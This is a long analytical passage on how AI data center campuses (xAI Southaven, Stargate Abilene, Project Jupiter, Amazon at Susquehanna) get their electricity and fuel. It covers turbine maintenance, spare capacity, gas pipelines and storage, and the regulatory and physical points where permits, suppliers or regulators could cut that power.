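By late November 2026, permit law had not led to a shutdown or a fine in Southaven. The ruling that the turbines weren't mobile came almost fifteen months after the first ones arrived, and in that time the fleet grew from 3 to a peak of 69. xAI says it has removed "nearly a dozen" turbines, which matches the 11 that the state scheduled to leave in August. The removals do constrain xAI, but it can replace the lost power with permanent turbines as it finishes them.

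Fines alone might not have changed xAI's plans, since the company could reasonably have decided to pay them and keep running the turbines. The penalties could exceed $100,000 a day for each violation, according to Legal Reader. If the court treated each of the first 27 turbines as a separate violation, the total would be about $2.7 million a day. Those turbines could deliver about 505 MW. At Thomas's estimate of AI revenue, the computing they power would bring in $14–17 million a day before costs.

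An injunction is still possible and would be much harder for xAI to absorb. The Clean Air Act also gives the EPA emergency powers against dangerous pollution, but the agency's head supported the effort to end the lawsuit. Permit law had more effect in Vineland because the plant there had not started, and each month of delay cost Nebius money. xAI could keep computing during the lawsuit because the Southaven turbines were already running.

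## Stargate Abilene and the upkeep of gas turbines

xAI kept its turbines running through a lawsuit, but nobody can keep a turbine running without repairs. A campus that makes its own power needs spare parts and specialist workshops, and most of these belong to other companies. In principle, anyone who can withhold them can slow the campus down. How quickly that would work depends on how often the machines need service and how many spares the owner has.

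### The plant at Abilene

OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank chose Abilene, Texas, for the first campus of their data center program, Stargate. Crusoe built it, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the last two of its eight buildings began operating around November 1, 2026, raising the power supplied to the chips to 824 MW. Including cooling and other equipment, the campus is due to draw about 1.2 GW.

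Ten gas turbines with a combined nameplate capacity of 360 MW stand beside the buildings. Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* uses satellite images to date their construction to between December 2024 and January 2026. Five are LM2500XPRESS units from GE Vernova. A notice from the state's environmental regulator, TCEQ's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application*, lists the capacity of each as 34.1 MW. The other five are Titan 350 turbines from a Caterpillar subsidiary, at about 38 MW each.

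The campus also draws on the Texas grid. A 200 MW substation was large enough for the first two buildings, and a second substation, of 1 GW, looked complete in satellite images by late July 2026. In early 2025, insideHPC's *Crusoe Expands AI Data Center Campus in Abilene to 1.2 GW* described the turbines as backup for a 1.2 GW grid connection. Crusoe later told the news site Floodlight the same. But Floodlight found, in *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used to build*, that the permit allows the turbines to run continuously, and its thermal camera recorded one running in late March 2026. Cleanview suggests that the turbines may have powered training runs until the larger grid connection was ready.

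Without the grid, the ten turbines could power at most 30 percent of the full campus. The site's 62 diesel generators could power more of it until their fuel ran out. Whoever controls the grid connection can therefore shut down much, but not all, of the computing at Abilene.

That share may shrink. Crusoe has ordered 29 of the GE Vernova turbines, which total nearly 1 GW. It hasn't announced where they will go, but Cleanview thinks most or all could be for Abilene. The developers have applied to install 41 more turbines there, and Global Energy Monitor's *Longhorn Data Center power station* lists a planned addition of 1,398 MW. Crusoe is also building a campus next door for Microsoft, with its own 900 MW plant and batteries, and expects to power up the first building in mid-2027 (Crusoe, 2026).

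Cooling problems seem to have caused at least the best-documented outage at Abilene. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, citing The Information, reports that faults in power and cooling equipment took the campus offline for days at a time in its first winter. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI scrap planned 600MW Abilene expansion* traces a multi-day outage to winter weather that disrupted the liquid cooling. Neither account singles out the turbines, which Crusoe finished only that January. A grid connection doesn't protect chips from a cooling failure, so these outages are weak evidence about whether private power is reliable.

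### How an aeroderivative turbine works and wears

An aeroderivative turbine is built around the core of a jet engine. Rows of spinning blades compress air and push it into a chamber where gas burns. The hot exhaust expands through a first turbine, which drives the compressor, and then through a second, the power turbine, which turns an electric generator. In an aircraft, that last step would provide thrust instead.

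The parts nearest the flame usually wear out first. These parts, called the *hot section*, are the combustion chamber, the first turbine blades, and the fixed nozzles that direct gas onto those blades. As the blades and nozzles wear, the engine loses power or burns more fuel. A mechanic quoted by NAVAIR, the US Navy's aviation command, said this is usually why ships' LM2500 engines come in for overhaul.

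Bearings can fail with less warning. At a 2025 meeting of turbine owners, GE Vernova attributed most bearing failures to contamination by hard particles and knew of no reliable early sign, according to Combined Cycle Journal's *2025 WTUI Recap*. Compressor blades can also crack where they join the rotor. Combined Cycle Journal's *Western Turbine Users (WTUI)* describes an LM2500 with 50,000 hours of service and no maintenance records, in which three compressor blades broke loose and went through the machine.

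Manufacturers measure service intervals in running hours. A turbine or engine that runs almost continuously, with breaks for maintenance, accumulates about 8,000 hours a year.

| Machine | Hot-section or cylinder-head work | Major overhaul | Years to overhaul |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM2500 aeroderivative turbine | 25,000 hours | 48,000 hours | 6 |
| Older GE heavy-duty turbine | about 24,000 hours | about 48,000 hours | 6 |
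| Caterpillar piston engine | 20,000 hours | 80,000 hours | 10 |
| Jenbacher piston engine | varies by model | 60,000 or 80,000 hours | 7.5–10 |

GE Vernova gave the LM2500 intervals at the owners' meeting, and the piston engine intervals come from Holbrook and colleagues. The investment bank Jefferies is less optimistic about some piston engines, putting their first major maintenance at 40,000 to 80,000 hours, according to Latitude Media. Jefferies concludes that an engine could support a data center for more than 11 years at 80 percent output, but that holds only at the top of the range. At 40,000 hours, the engine would need major work in less than six years.

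Some LM2500 owners reported that hot-section parts lasted well under 25,000 hours, while others got nearly 50,000. Owners therefore inspect the engine with a *borescope*, a camera on a thin tube, to decide when it needs maintenance. GE Vernova halves the maintenance intervals for engines that run on diesel. The developers at Abilene have asked to burn diesel in each of the five LM2500s for up to 200 hours a year. That would use up about 400 hours of each engine's life a year, too little to change the schedule much.

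Routine work is needed more often, and site staff can do most of it. They replace air filters as dust clogs them, check the oil for metal particles and wash deposits off the compressor blades. Piston engines also need frequent oil changes. OpenAI's off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will have more than 500 Jenbacher engines. If each needed new oil every 2,000 hours, for example, staff would do five or six oil changes a day.

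### Who repairs the engines

An LM2500 is easier to repair than a heavy turbine because the owner can lift out the whole engine and put in another. An outage for this exchange can be as short as two days, according to GE's *Aeroderivative gas turbines*. GE Vernova once delivered a replacement engine to a wood manufacturer in Spain in four days. It also leases engines to owners while their own are away for repair.

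Smaller jobs go to regional service centers. GE Vernova's *Explore Level-2 service centers repair capabilities* gives four to six days for a standard hot-section repair, depending on the model. An engine that needs an overhaul goes to a *depot*, a workshop that can take it apart completely, repair each section and test it after reassembly. GE Vernova's *Aero service depots* lists depots in Avenza, Italy, and Port Klang, Malaysia, and GE (2003) announced the first LM2500 overhaul at its expanded depot in Houston.

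Other companies compete for this work. ProEnergy promises an LM2500 overhaul in 120 days or less and keeps spare hot sections in stock (*Depot Services*). It also sells parts that the original manufacturer didn't make. An order that bound only GE Vernova would therefore give incomplete control, because an American owner could use another company.

Owners describe longer waits than the repair companies advertise. At the 2025 meeting, some said their engines had spent more than a year in depots, and others had trouble finding replacement parts. They also doubted that long-term service agreements, under which a supplier maintains the machines, had made repairs faster.

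Some data centers leave generation and upkeep to a power company. VoltaGrid, for example, owns its engines and sells electricity under long contracts that guarantee capacity and uptime. The data center then has no turbines to maintain, but a court or regulator could order its supplier to stop generating.

If all 29 turbines in Crusoe's order ran 8,000 hours a year, each would need an overhaul every six years and a hot-section repair about halfway between overhauls. The fleet would need almost five of each a year, so an engine would be due for service every five or six weeks. At the prices in VBR Turbine Partners' *Hot section and major overhaul process* (2025), this work would cost roughly €11–18 million a year. The computing these turbines could power would bring in about $10 billion a year at Thomas's rate.

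The owner would therefore worry more about delays than price. One or two of the 29 engines would be away for overhaul at any time if each overhaul took 120 days, and almost five if each took a year.

Turbines used only for backup last much longer. At 500 hours a year, an LM2500 would take 50 years to reach its first scheduled hot-section repair, though frequent starts and long idle periods also cause damage. A campus that uses its turbines this way needs little work from the repair depots but relies on the grid for its regular power.

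### How many spare turbines a campus needs

Suppose an off-grid campus has ten equal turbines and needs eight of them. Each is available 95 percent of the time, and a failure in one doesn't affect the others. The chance that all ten are available is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or 59.87 percent. The chance of exactly nine is 31.51 percent, and the chance of exactly eight is 7.46 percent. Adding these together, the plant can meet the full load about 98.8 percent of the time. The same calculation shows what extra turbines would add:

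| Turbines installed | Share of time the full load is met | Hours short per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.8% | 101 |
| 11 | 99.84% | 14 |
| 12 | 99.98% | 1.6 |

The eleventh turbine removes most of the shortfall. With twelve, the plant comes close to the 99.99 percent availability that data center operators normally expect, but the owner has bought 1.5 times the capacity the load requires. Most shortfalls would also be partial. When seven turbines are available instead of eight, the campus has to switch off only an eighth of its load.

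Staggering planned maintenance can replace some of the spare capacity. EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, attributes more than 70 percent of gas turbine downtime to planned maintenance. If 70 percent of the downtime in the ten-turbine example were planned, and the owner never serviced two turbines at once, the shortfall would drop from 101 hours a year to about 25.

Turbines on one site share a gas supply, a control system and the same weather, so one fault can stop them all. The calculation misses this because it treats failures as independent, which makes it very unlikely that all ten turbines would be down together. A shared fault probably explains why the off-grid data center in Virginia lost its turbines for a day in July 2026, though Axios gave no cause. Extra turbines would not have helped if they had depended on the same systems.

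Diesel backup can keep a campus computing, but it draws public attention. The site's diesel generators ran when smoke from Canadian wildfires had already polluted the air. Residents complained of burning lungs and 60-decibel noise, and a local official called for new laws to regulate the generators.

### Why AI loads damage generators

Swings in the chips' power use can also damage a power plant. During training, the chips all calculate at once and then pause together to exchange results, so their power use jumps and drops each time. On the public grid, many large generators share each swing, but on an isolated site a few generators have to absorb it.

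A connected line of shafts joins a turbine to its generator. When the chips suddenly draw more power, the generator becomes harder to turn while the turbine keeps pushing as before, so the shaft between them twists slightly. When the load drops, the shaft springs back. If the load rises and falls at the rate at which the shaft naturally twists back and forth, each twist adds to the last, and the metal eventually cracks from fatigue.

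At xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis, the load fluctuated by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, which Holbrook and colleagues say used up the life of the shafts. For *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*, Malik (2026) interviewed more than three dozen power specialists, almost all of whom had seen signs of physical stress at AI sites. One said that turbines at Colossus had developed cracks, and several described broken crankshafts on small gas engines. A person involved in financing data centers said uptime at some sites was close to 80 percent.

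These accounts are mostly anonymous, and some of the named specialists sell equipment that smooths power. Still, buyers have acted on the problem. xAI installed 150 MW of Tesla batteries at Colossus 1 to deal with the jitter. The developer of a 2.67 GW campus for Microsoft in West Texas told Malik that it had added engineering time to meet Microsoft's reliability target, which pushes the first power from 2027 to 2028.

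A battery absorbs a swing by charging when the chips' demand drops and discharging when it rises, so the turbine sees a nearly steady load. A 20 MW swing that lasts an eighth of a second moves only about 0.7 kilowatt-hours, less than a clothes dryer uses in an hour. But the battery has to deliver that energy at high power, and at three swings a second it would do so more than 90 million times in a year of continuous training. The data center advisory firm Uptime Institute and others told Malik that some batteries had needed replacing within months or even weeks.

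Developers are therefore buying a lot of batteries. Liberty Energy, which supplies power to data centers, told investors that its data center clients install, on average, half as much battery power as gas power. At Meta's campus in Bowling Green, Ohio, Thomas found plans for 339 MW of batteries beside a 350 MW gas plant. Operators can also smooth the load with software that runs meaningless calculations on idle chips, but this wastes electricity.

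Two engineering studies support the use of batteries, though both rely on simulation. In *Resilient Design and Optimal Operation of Battery Energy Storage Systems*, Haggi and Morankar (2026) modeled, second by second, a data center with two sets of batteries: one next to the chips to smooth swings in power demand before they reach the turbines, and one beside the generators to fill in when a generator fails. In *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers*, Ghosh, Mohammed and Sadi (2026) simulated gas generators with *grid-forming* batteries, whose electronics set the site's voltage and frequency instead of following a signal from the grid. They found that this combination could reliably run a data center before it was connected to the grid.

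Batteries are more useful for protecting the turbines than for replacing them. The Bowling Green batteries hold 678 MWh, enough for two hours at full power. If a campus lost its gas plant, its operators would have time to save their work but couldn't keep computing for long.

### How long turbines run without their maker

Sanctions provide the best test of what happens when a manufacturer withdraws. In June 2022, Canadian sanctions imposed after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine stranded a turbine from the Nord Stream 1 gas pipeline in Montreal, where Siemens Energy had sent it for overhaul. The turbine was aeroderivative, like those at Abilene. Gazprom, the Russian state gas company, blamed turbine problems as it cut the pipeline's flow to 40 percent of capacity that month and to 20 percent in July. It stopped the flow completely at the start of September, citing an oil leak.

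The stranded engine shows how quickly a foreign depot can become unreachable. But the episode is poor evidence that the pipeline's turbines could not have kept running, because Gazprom also had a political reason to cut Europe's gas. Siemens Energy said a leak of that kind wouldn't normally stop a turbine and workers could seal it on-site. The German government called the turbine dispute a pretext.

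Russia, however, has installed and run Western gas turbines without the manufacturers' support. In 2017 a Russian state company moved four large Siemens turbines to occupied Crimea, in breach of European sanctions and its contract with Siemens. Siemens demanded them back, but Russian contractors installed them, and the two power plants reached full capacity in 2019. After Western manufacturers pulled out of Russia in 2022, Russian companies also took over repairs at plants on the mainland and worked on making substitute parts. Some breakdowns still occurred, but Russia's foreign-built gas plants did not fail all at once.

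Iran has had much longer to adapt. The Iranian company MAPNA obtained a license from Italy's Ansaldo to build a large Siemens-designed turbine, and also learned to make the blades. Iran has serious power shortages, but they aren't a good measure of how well the turbines have lasted, because much of the problem comes from fuel shortages, drought and low investment. Both countries' governments also wanted the turbines to keep running and could put national industries to work on them, an advantage that a data center company would lack.

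As a rough estimate based on the maintenance intervals, a new LM2500 running continuously would need its first hot-section repair after about three years. On an AI campus with 29 turbines of mixed ages, about ten would come due for major work each year. If the owner could get no repairs and retired each turbine when its major work came due, the campus would have none left after about three years.

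An owner cut off from parts and repairs would probably run the engines past their maintenance due dates and strip broken ones for parts. The owner could also reduce the load, which slows wear. Combined Cycle Journal's *Are your GE B/E-Class hot parts and rotor* describes a heavy GE turbine in the Midwest that averaged 84 percent of its rated output and ran for more than 50,000 hours without a major inspection. When engineers opened it, they found very few problems. Cutting off parts and repairs could therefore shrink a campus over several years, but it would be far too slow to stop a training run that lasts a few months.

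## Project Jupiter and the gas pipeline it was refused

A New Mexico state official has refused to let a gas pipeline cross public land to supply Project Jupiter, a campus in Doña Ana County where Oracle plans to run AI for OpenAI. The campus would generate nearly all its own electricity from that gas, so it would need a continuous supply.

### From turbines to fuel cells

The developers, Stack and BorderPlex Digital Assets, have talked of investing up to $165 billion in four buildings on 1,400 acres (Stan, 2026, *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year*). Their first plan relied on gas turbines, with diesel generators for backup. The turbines would have fed two "microgrids", private power networks that *Building a Sustainable Future in New Mexico* (Pitcock, 2026) described as independent of the local grid.

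In April 2026 the developers dropped the turbines and diesel generators for up to 2.45 GW of fuel cells from Bloom Energy. Oracle has since expanded the order to 2.8 GW. Robin (2026), writing for Oracle in *We've Overhauled Project Jupiter's Power Plan*, says the only grid connection will be a small substation for the office building and for starting up equipment, with limited backup power in an emergency.

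The new plan is cleaner, but it makes the campus more dependent on the pipeline. Diesel generators can run on fuel stored on site. Without them, almost all the backup consists of spare fuel cells, which need the same gas as the others.

### Why a fuel cell needs a steady supply

A solid oxide fuel cell is a thin ceramic plate with a porous electrode on each side, and it runs at roughly 700 to 900°C. Air flows past one electrode, where oxygen picks up electrons and becomes charged ions. The hot ceramic lets these ions through but blocks electrons. On the other side, the ions react with hydrogen and carbon monoxide, which the system makes from natural gas and steam. This reaction releases electrons, which can return to the air side only through an outside circuit, where their flow forms an electric current. One cell produces about a volt or less, so manufacturers stack many together.

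This process produces water and carbon dioxide, just as burning the gas would, although Bloom Energy's *Powering AI Data Centers* (2026) emphasizes that nothing burns. *Project Jupiter air permit hearing set for October in Sunland Park* (D'Ammassa, 2026) puts the project's projected greenhouse gas emissions at 10.1 million tons a year, about twice Albuquerque's.

A fuel cell holds almost no fuel, so its output falls sharply soon after the gas stops. Losing gas while the cell is hot can also damage it, because oxygen reacts with the nickel in the fuel-side electrode. Operators prevent this by cooling the cell under a protective gas. If it cools fully, they must reheat it slowly to avoid cracking the ceramic, so the campus could lose many hours of computing after a short gas interruption.

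### A refusal over 0.63 miles

Transwestern, a subsidiary of the Dallas company Energy Transfer, wants to build the pipeline, which it calls the Green Chile Project. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) must approve pipelines that form part of the interstate network. FERC's *Notice of Schedule for the Preparation of an Environmental Assessment* (2026) describes 17.8 miles of 24-inch pipe from the El Paso Natural Gas system to the campus. Transwestern's application, summarized in the Federal Register (2026), put the cost at about $60 million.

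Most of the route crosses federal and private land, but 0.63 miles cross state trust land, which New Mexico uses to earn money for schools, hospitals and universities. Stephanie Garcia Richard, the elected commissioner of public lands, refused access in March. Her office told the company to find a route that avoided trust land, according to Source New Mexico's *NM state land commissioner rejects application for gas pipeline* (2026). Energy Transfer asked her to reconsider, and she refused again on July 14.

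Garcia Richard refused the pipeline on the legal ground that it was not in the best interest of the state trust. The New Mexico State Land Office's *New Mexico Land Commissioner Garcia Richard Again Denies Request* (2026) lists the campus's greenhouse gas emissions and its expected strain on water among her reasons. Acting as a landowner, she could consider what the pipeline was for, which gave her more freedom than the Montana air regulators, who had to approve NYDIG's engines once the engines met the standards.

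Energy Transfer had 30 days to appeal. *New Mexico land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter-related pipeline* (Bowling, 2026) reports that the company would not say whether it planned to, only that it was continuing to work through the permits. Oracle responded by promising jobs and local investment, and said the campus was on schedule. Yet in May it had told FERC that "time is of the essence" and that delay would endanger the project's broader goals.

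The refusal may not stop the pipeline. Energy Transfer could go around the parcel or apply again to Garcia Richard's successor, who takes office in January 2027. The company could also try to take the land. The Natural Gas Act lets a company with FERC's approval ask a court to condemn the land a pipeline needs, and the US Supreme Court held in *PennEast Pipeline v. New Jersey* (2021) that this includes state-owned land.

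In August, Transwestern moved the pipeline's start date from August 15, 2026, to February 1, 2027. The state's refusals were not the only cause of the delay, though Stan attributes it to them. Transwestern had applied under a fast-track procedure that approves a project automatically if nobody protests. FERC's staff protested in April because the company had not supplied a required document about historic sites, and the protest triggered a full review. FERC then scheduled its environmental assessment for September 4, with 30 days for comment, so the pipeline could not have started in August even if Garcia Richard had said yes.

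Opponents also fought the pipeline through the federal review. In October the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, objected that FERC's assessment had ignored emissions from the campus itself. *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission's review* (Bowling, 2026) quotes him as writing that "Project Jupiter in its current form cannot function without the pipeline."

That month Oracle was still waiting for approval and considering trucking in gas, as it has done for more than a year at a data center in Salt Lake City (Gentin, *Oracle to consider delivering natural gas by truck to Project Jupiter*, 2026). The fuel cells also needed an air permit. The state Supreme Court had allowed that process to resume in September, after rejecting two challenges (KSFR, *New Mexico Supreme Court rejects 2 Project Jupiter challenges*, 2026). The permit's timetable was still in dispute at the end of October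 (Searchlight New Mexico, *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit*, 2026).

### How long the campus could run with the valve closed

Transwestern seems to have sized the pipeline for the whole plant. The planned capacity is 400,000 dekatherms a day (a dekatherm is one million Btu), and the 2.45 GW plant would need about 401,000 at full output. This estimate assumes that the fuel cells turn 50 percent of the gas's energy into electricity, a reasonable average over their working life. The plant would produce 58,800 megawatt-hours a day and need twice that much energy in fuel, with each megawatt-hour equal to 3.412 million Btu.

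That is about 387 million cubic feet of gas a day, or 158 million per gigawatt. A gigawatt of turbines as efficient as the one at NYDIG's Hulk site would need 234 million. Project Jupiter would probably use less than the full amount, because Robin says the plant will have more capacity than the campus needs.

Cooling natural gas to about −160°C turns it into a liquid that takes up roughly one six-hundredth of the space. Even so, a day's supply at full output would be about 4.8 million gallons. The table compares some possible ways to store the gas, using typical tank sizes. The first row assumes that the valve at the far end of the new pipeline is shut and that the campus can use all the gas left inside.

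| Store | Gas held (cubic feet) | Time at 2.45 GW |
|---|---|---|
| The 17.8-mile pipeline itself | about 20 million | just over an hour |
| Ten 100,000-gallon tanks | 80 million | 5 hours |
| One large tank of the kind gas utilities use for winter peaks | 1 billion | 2.6 days |
| One tank of the size used at export terminals | 3.8 billion | 10 days |

In practice the pipeline would last less than an hour, because the pressure would drop too low before it emptied.

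Oracle could afford to store more gas. The utility Piedmont Natural Gas spent about $250 million on a billion-cubic-foot storage site in North Carolina, a small fraction of the cost of a $165 billion campus. But such tanks need land and safety approvals, and on-site liquefaction equipment usually takes months to fill one. An operator could also make the fuel last longer by shutting down most of the chips. At a tenth of full output, or 245 MW, a billion cubic feet would last almost 26 days and still supply enough power for a large training run.

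Trucks could supply the first part of the campus but not all of it. A tanker carries about 10,000 gallons of liquefied gas, so 100 MW of fuel cells would need about 20 deliveries a day. The full plant would need about 480 deliveries a day, or one every three minutes. That is about 4.8 million gallons a day, and many of the plants that supply trucks make only a few hundred thousand.

### Following the gas back to the wells

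The Green Chile pipeline would be a *lateral*, a branch that carries gas from a main line to one customer. The main line belongs to El Paso Natural Gas, which brings gas from the Permian Basin of west Texas and southeastern New Mexico and from the San Juan Basin farther north. Smaller *gathering* pipes carry gas from the wells to a processing plant, which removes water, carbon dioxide and heavier fuels such as propane before the gas reaches the main line. Gas loses pressure as it moves, so compressor stations along the line restore it. Most compressors burn gas from the pipeline, but some run on electricity from the public grid.

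| Link | What keeps it running | Who can close or ration it |
|---|---|---|
| Lateral and its meter stations | Pressure from the main line | Transwestern; federal safety regulators if the pipe is dangerous |
| Main line and compressors | Pipeline gas, or grid electricity at some stations | El Paso Natural Gas, under rules that FERC approves; the president in a declared gas emergency |
| Processing plant | Often grid electricity | Its owner; state environmental regulators |
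| Gathering pipes and wells | Gas engines or grid electricity | Producers; state oil and gas regulators |

Pipeline companies sell *firm* service, which reserves space in the pipe, and *interruptible* service, which they cut first when space is short. A campus without another fuel would want firm service, but reserved space does not help if the wells stop producing. In a severe shortage, the Natural Gas Policy Act of 1978 lets the president direct gas to homes, small businesses and hospitals ahead of large industrial users.

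A pipeline company can close a valve within minutes during an accident, but it cannot drop a customer just because it wants to. The Natural Gas Act requires FERC's approval before a company abandons an interstate service. FERC oversees the gas trade, and that role gives it no obvious reason to cut off a customer because of what the customer's computers are doing.

### When gas and electricity failed together

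The Texas freeze of February 2021 showed how a grid failure can affect a gas customer that isn't on the grid. Water and other liquids froze in wells and gathering pipes, and gas production began to drop before the blackouts. The US Energy Information Administration reported that the state's output fell from 21.3 billion cubic feet a day in the week ending February 13 to 11.8 billion on February 17.

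Power plants were failing at the same time, many because they froze and others because they could not get enough gas. Early on February 15, the Texas grid operator ordered utilities to cut off customers to keep the grid from collapsing, and the cuts eventually reached 20 GW. Some of the cuts shut off electricity to wells, processing plants and compressors, which further reduced the gas supply to power plants.

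Many gas companies had never told their utilities that their sites were critical. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin found 67 electricity meters in the fuel supply chain enrolled in a program that paid their owners to disconnect in an emergency. Federal investigators attributed more of the lost gas production to freezing than to power cuts, so the blackouts made the shortage worse but did not start it. Texas has since required gas companies to identify critical sites and protect them against cold.

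An off-grid campus would have been exempt from the order to cut electricity use, but it would still have competed for the remaining gas. New Mexico had already had a milder gas shortage in February 2011, when cold weather and blackouts in Texas reduced the flow of gas into the state and about 30,000 customers lost their heating supply. A campus the size of Project Jupiter would have added a very large new demand to the same network.

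### From a wire to a pipe

Supplying Project Jupiter through a gas pipeline instead of a grid connection replaces one outside control point with another. If the campus has no large fuel store, closing the pipeline lateral would stop nearly all its computing within about an hour. The lateral would also be an unusually precise place to intervene because it would serve only this campus, whereas rationing gas farther upstream would also affect homes and power plants.

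Once the gas is flowing, however, the pipeline companies and the federal government will have most of the power to interrupt it. A state utility commission has little say over an interstate pipeline, and Garcia Richard's refusal concerned land for a pipeline that hadn't been built.

Oracle could also weaken that control by adding supplies. Energy Transfer plans a second branch, the Red Chile Lateral, just 50 feet from the first, according to Source New Mexico's *Proposed gas pipeline for Project Jupiter data center delayed to 2027* (2026). It would draw on a new main line running more than 500 miles from Waha, Texas, to Phoenix. If the lateral also serves the campus, closing the connection to El Paso Natural Gas would no longer be enough to cut off the campus. But Energy Transfer would own both branches, and both could carry gas from the Permian Basin, so a federal order to one company or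 a hard freeze in one region could still stop the supply.

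## Amazon's campus at the Susquehanna nuclear plant

At the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, Amazon tried co-location, taking power directly from a plant that stayed connected to the grid. Project Jupiter's developers, by contrast, want almost no connection to the public grid. Federal regulators blocked an expansion of Amazon's arrangement in 2024 and have since been writing rules for others like it.

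### A cable from the reactors

Susquehanna has two reactors of 1,260 MW each, and its majority owner, Talen Energy, developed a data center campus next door. In March 2024 Talen announced that it had sold the campus, planned for 960 MW, to Amazon's cloud computing business and had a long-term agreement to supply it from the plant (World Nuclear News' *Regulator rejects amended Susquehanna power agreement* (2024)). The data center's cable connects to the plant's wiring before the point where the plant's power enters the lines of the local utility, PPL.

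A power plant needs an interconnection agreement to use the grid. Susquehanna's is with PPL and PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C. A 2023 version of the agreement allowed 300 MW of data center load at the plant. In June 2024 PJM asked FERC, which regulates the interstate grid, to approve an increase to 480 MW, the most its studies found the grid could accommodate without upgrades.

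Under the new terms, the data center was not a customer of the grid. If its reactor stopped, protective equipment had to disconnect the data center before it could draw power from PPL's lines. The other reactor could take over only after PJM decided that the region could spare the electricity.

### Whether the data center used the grid

Exelon and American Electric Power, which own utilities in the region, objected that the data center would rely on the grid without paying for it. FERC's *Order Rejecting Amendments to Interconnection Service Agreement* (2024) records their argument that a nuclear plant can't operate without outside electricity, so a customer that depends on the plant also depends on the grid. Reactors usually run at a steady output while a data center's demand varies, so other power plants have to make up the difference. Susquehanna also couldn't provide a black start, meaning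 a restart without outside electricity.

The utilities could point to an incident in November 2023, when one reactor stopped unexpectedly and the data center drew power from the grid for several hours instead of from the other reactor. Susquehanna acknowledged this but said it had paid for the power and added protection. If a reactor failed again, duplicate signals would open a breaker and isolate the data center.

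Susquehanna responded that a customer who takes nothing from the grid should not have to pay toward its costs. Constellation and Vistra, which also own nuclear plants, agreed and pointed out that PPL had built no new transmission lines for the data center. Constellation added that if anyone was using the grid's balancing services, it was the plant, and that FERC had previously chosen not to charge power plants for them.

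The utilities also estimated that the arrangement could shift up to $140 million a year in costs onto other customers. They assumed a 480 MW data center running at 98 percent of full load, which would use about 4.1 million megawatt-hours a year. The charge therefore works out to about $34 per megawatt-hour. Susquehanna replied that the $140 million was simply the bill PPL would have sent if the data center had been its customer. PPL, which would have collected the money, agreed that the estimate was too high.

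Susquehanna had the better argument on the $140 million, because losing a sale does not create a new cost. The utilities had the better argument on the engineering. Even Constellation described a reactor's grid connection as mandatory, and PJM's independent market monitor called full isolation at a nuclear plant an "illusion."

The charge would have mattered little to Amazon if the campus ran AI, because it is less than 3 percent of what 480 MW of computing would earn at Thomas's rate.

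FERC rejected the amendment 2-1 on November 1, 2024, without settling the dispute about the grid. PJM had to prove that this plant needed terms that differed from the standard agreement. But it had taken many of the proposed terms from its general guidance on co-location, which suggested that they weren't specific to Susquehanna. Chairman Willie Phillips dissented, calling the decision a setback for reliability and national security. Commissioner Mark Christie voted to reject the amendment but said the arrangement might still be acceptable with better evidence. The earlier agreement for 300 MW remained in force, and Susquehanna challenged the rejection in a federal appeals court, according to FERC.

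### Moving the supply to the front of the meter

In June 2025 Talen and Amazon announced a different kind of deal, in which the plant feeds the grid, Talen sells the electricity to Amazon, and PPL delivers it. The 17-year power purchase agreement is worth $18 billion (Power Magazine's *Talen, Amazon Launch $18B Nuclear PPA*). It covers up to 1,920 MW, twice the planned size of the original campus and about three-quarters of the plant's capacity. Converge Digest's *Amazon expands nuclear power with Talen Energy* reports that deliveries are due to reach the full amount by 2032 and continue until at least 2042. Amazon can also use the power at other sites in Pennsylvania.

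Utility Dive reported that Talen said the new arrangement did not need FERC's approval. The existing 300 MW was due to move to the front of the meter in spring 2026, after work on the transmission lines. American Nuclear Society's *Talen and Amazon expand their partnership for Pennsylvania* gives the same planned date. Neither account confirms that the switch took place, so part of the campus may have stayed on the direct connection after that.

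The new contract makes Amazon's supply more reliable, because other plants on the grid can cover for a reactor that stops. It also gives PPL more control, because once all the campus's power arrives over PPL's lines, the utility can shut down whatever Amazon's backup generators can't support.

### New rules for co-located data centers

Amazon's change of plan left the question of co-location open for other developers. By late 2024 they had asked PJM to study nearly 8.5 GW of co-located load, according to Sidley's *FERC Charts a New Path for Large Load Co-Location in PJM*.

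FERC's *Order on Show Cause Proceeding, Directing Compliance Filings, Establishing Paper Hearing* (2025) found in December 2025 that PJM's rules on co-location were too unclear to be lawful. It told PJM to make every plant that serves a co-located data center name a transmission customer, such as a utility or power marketer, to buy grid service for the data center. That customer can choose PJM's ordinary network service or one of three new services, which K&L Gates' *FERC Orders PJM to Reform Tariff for Co-Located Generation and Load* describes:

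| Service | What the data center can draw from the grid | When PJM can cut it |
|---|---|---|
| Network service (existing) | Its whole demand | With other firm customers |
| Interim network service | Its whole demand, while it waits for grid upgrades | Before firm customers |
| Firm contract demand | Up to a fixed limit, for at least a year | With other firm customers |
| Non-firm contract demand | Up to a fixed limit, when the lines have room, for an hour to a month at a time | Before firm customers |

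FERC settled many of the terms on June 18, 2026, in its *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing* (2026). National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation* (2026) reports that a data center that never expects to need the grid can reserve zero megawatts of non-firm service, but its transmission customer must still pay for black start and for regulation, the constant small adjustments that keep supply and demand in balance. PJM will base both charges on the data center's full demand, including what its own plant supplies.

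FERC therefore accepted much of the utilities' argument at Susquehanna. But it found too little evidence to justify an extra charge for data centers that reserve little or nothing and still depend on the grid to stay synchronized. Commissioner Chang (2026) supported the order but said she was ready to revisit the issue if costs did shift to other customers.

Data centers on any of the new services must have equipment that limits how much power they draw from the grid. Suppose a 500 MW data center reserves 100 MW of firm service and its power plant fails. The equipment must hold its draw to 100 MW, so the operator must supply the other 400 MW from batteries and generators or switch off the chips that use it. FERC required the equipment because it doubted that penalties alone would keep data centers within their limits. An AI company might prefer to pay a fine, as xAI could have done in Southaven.

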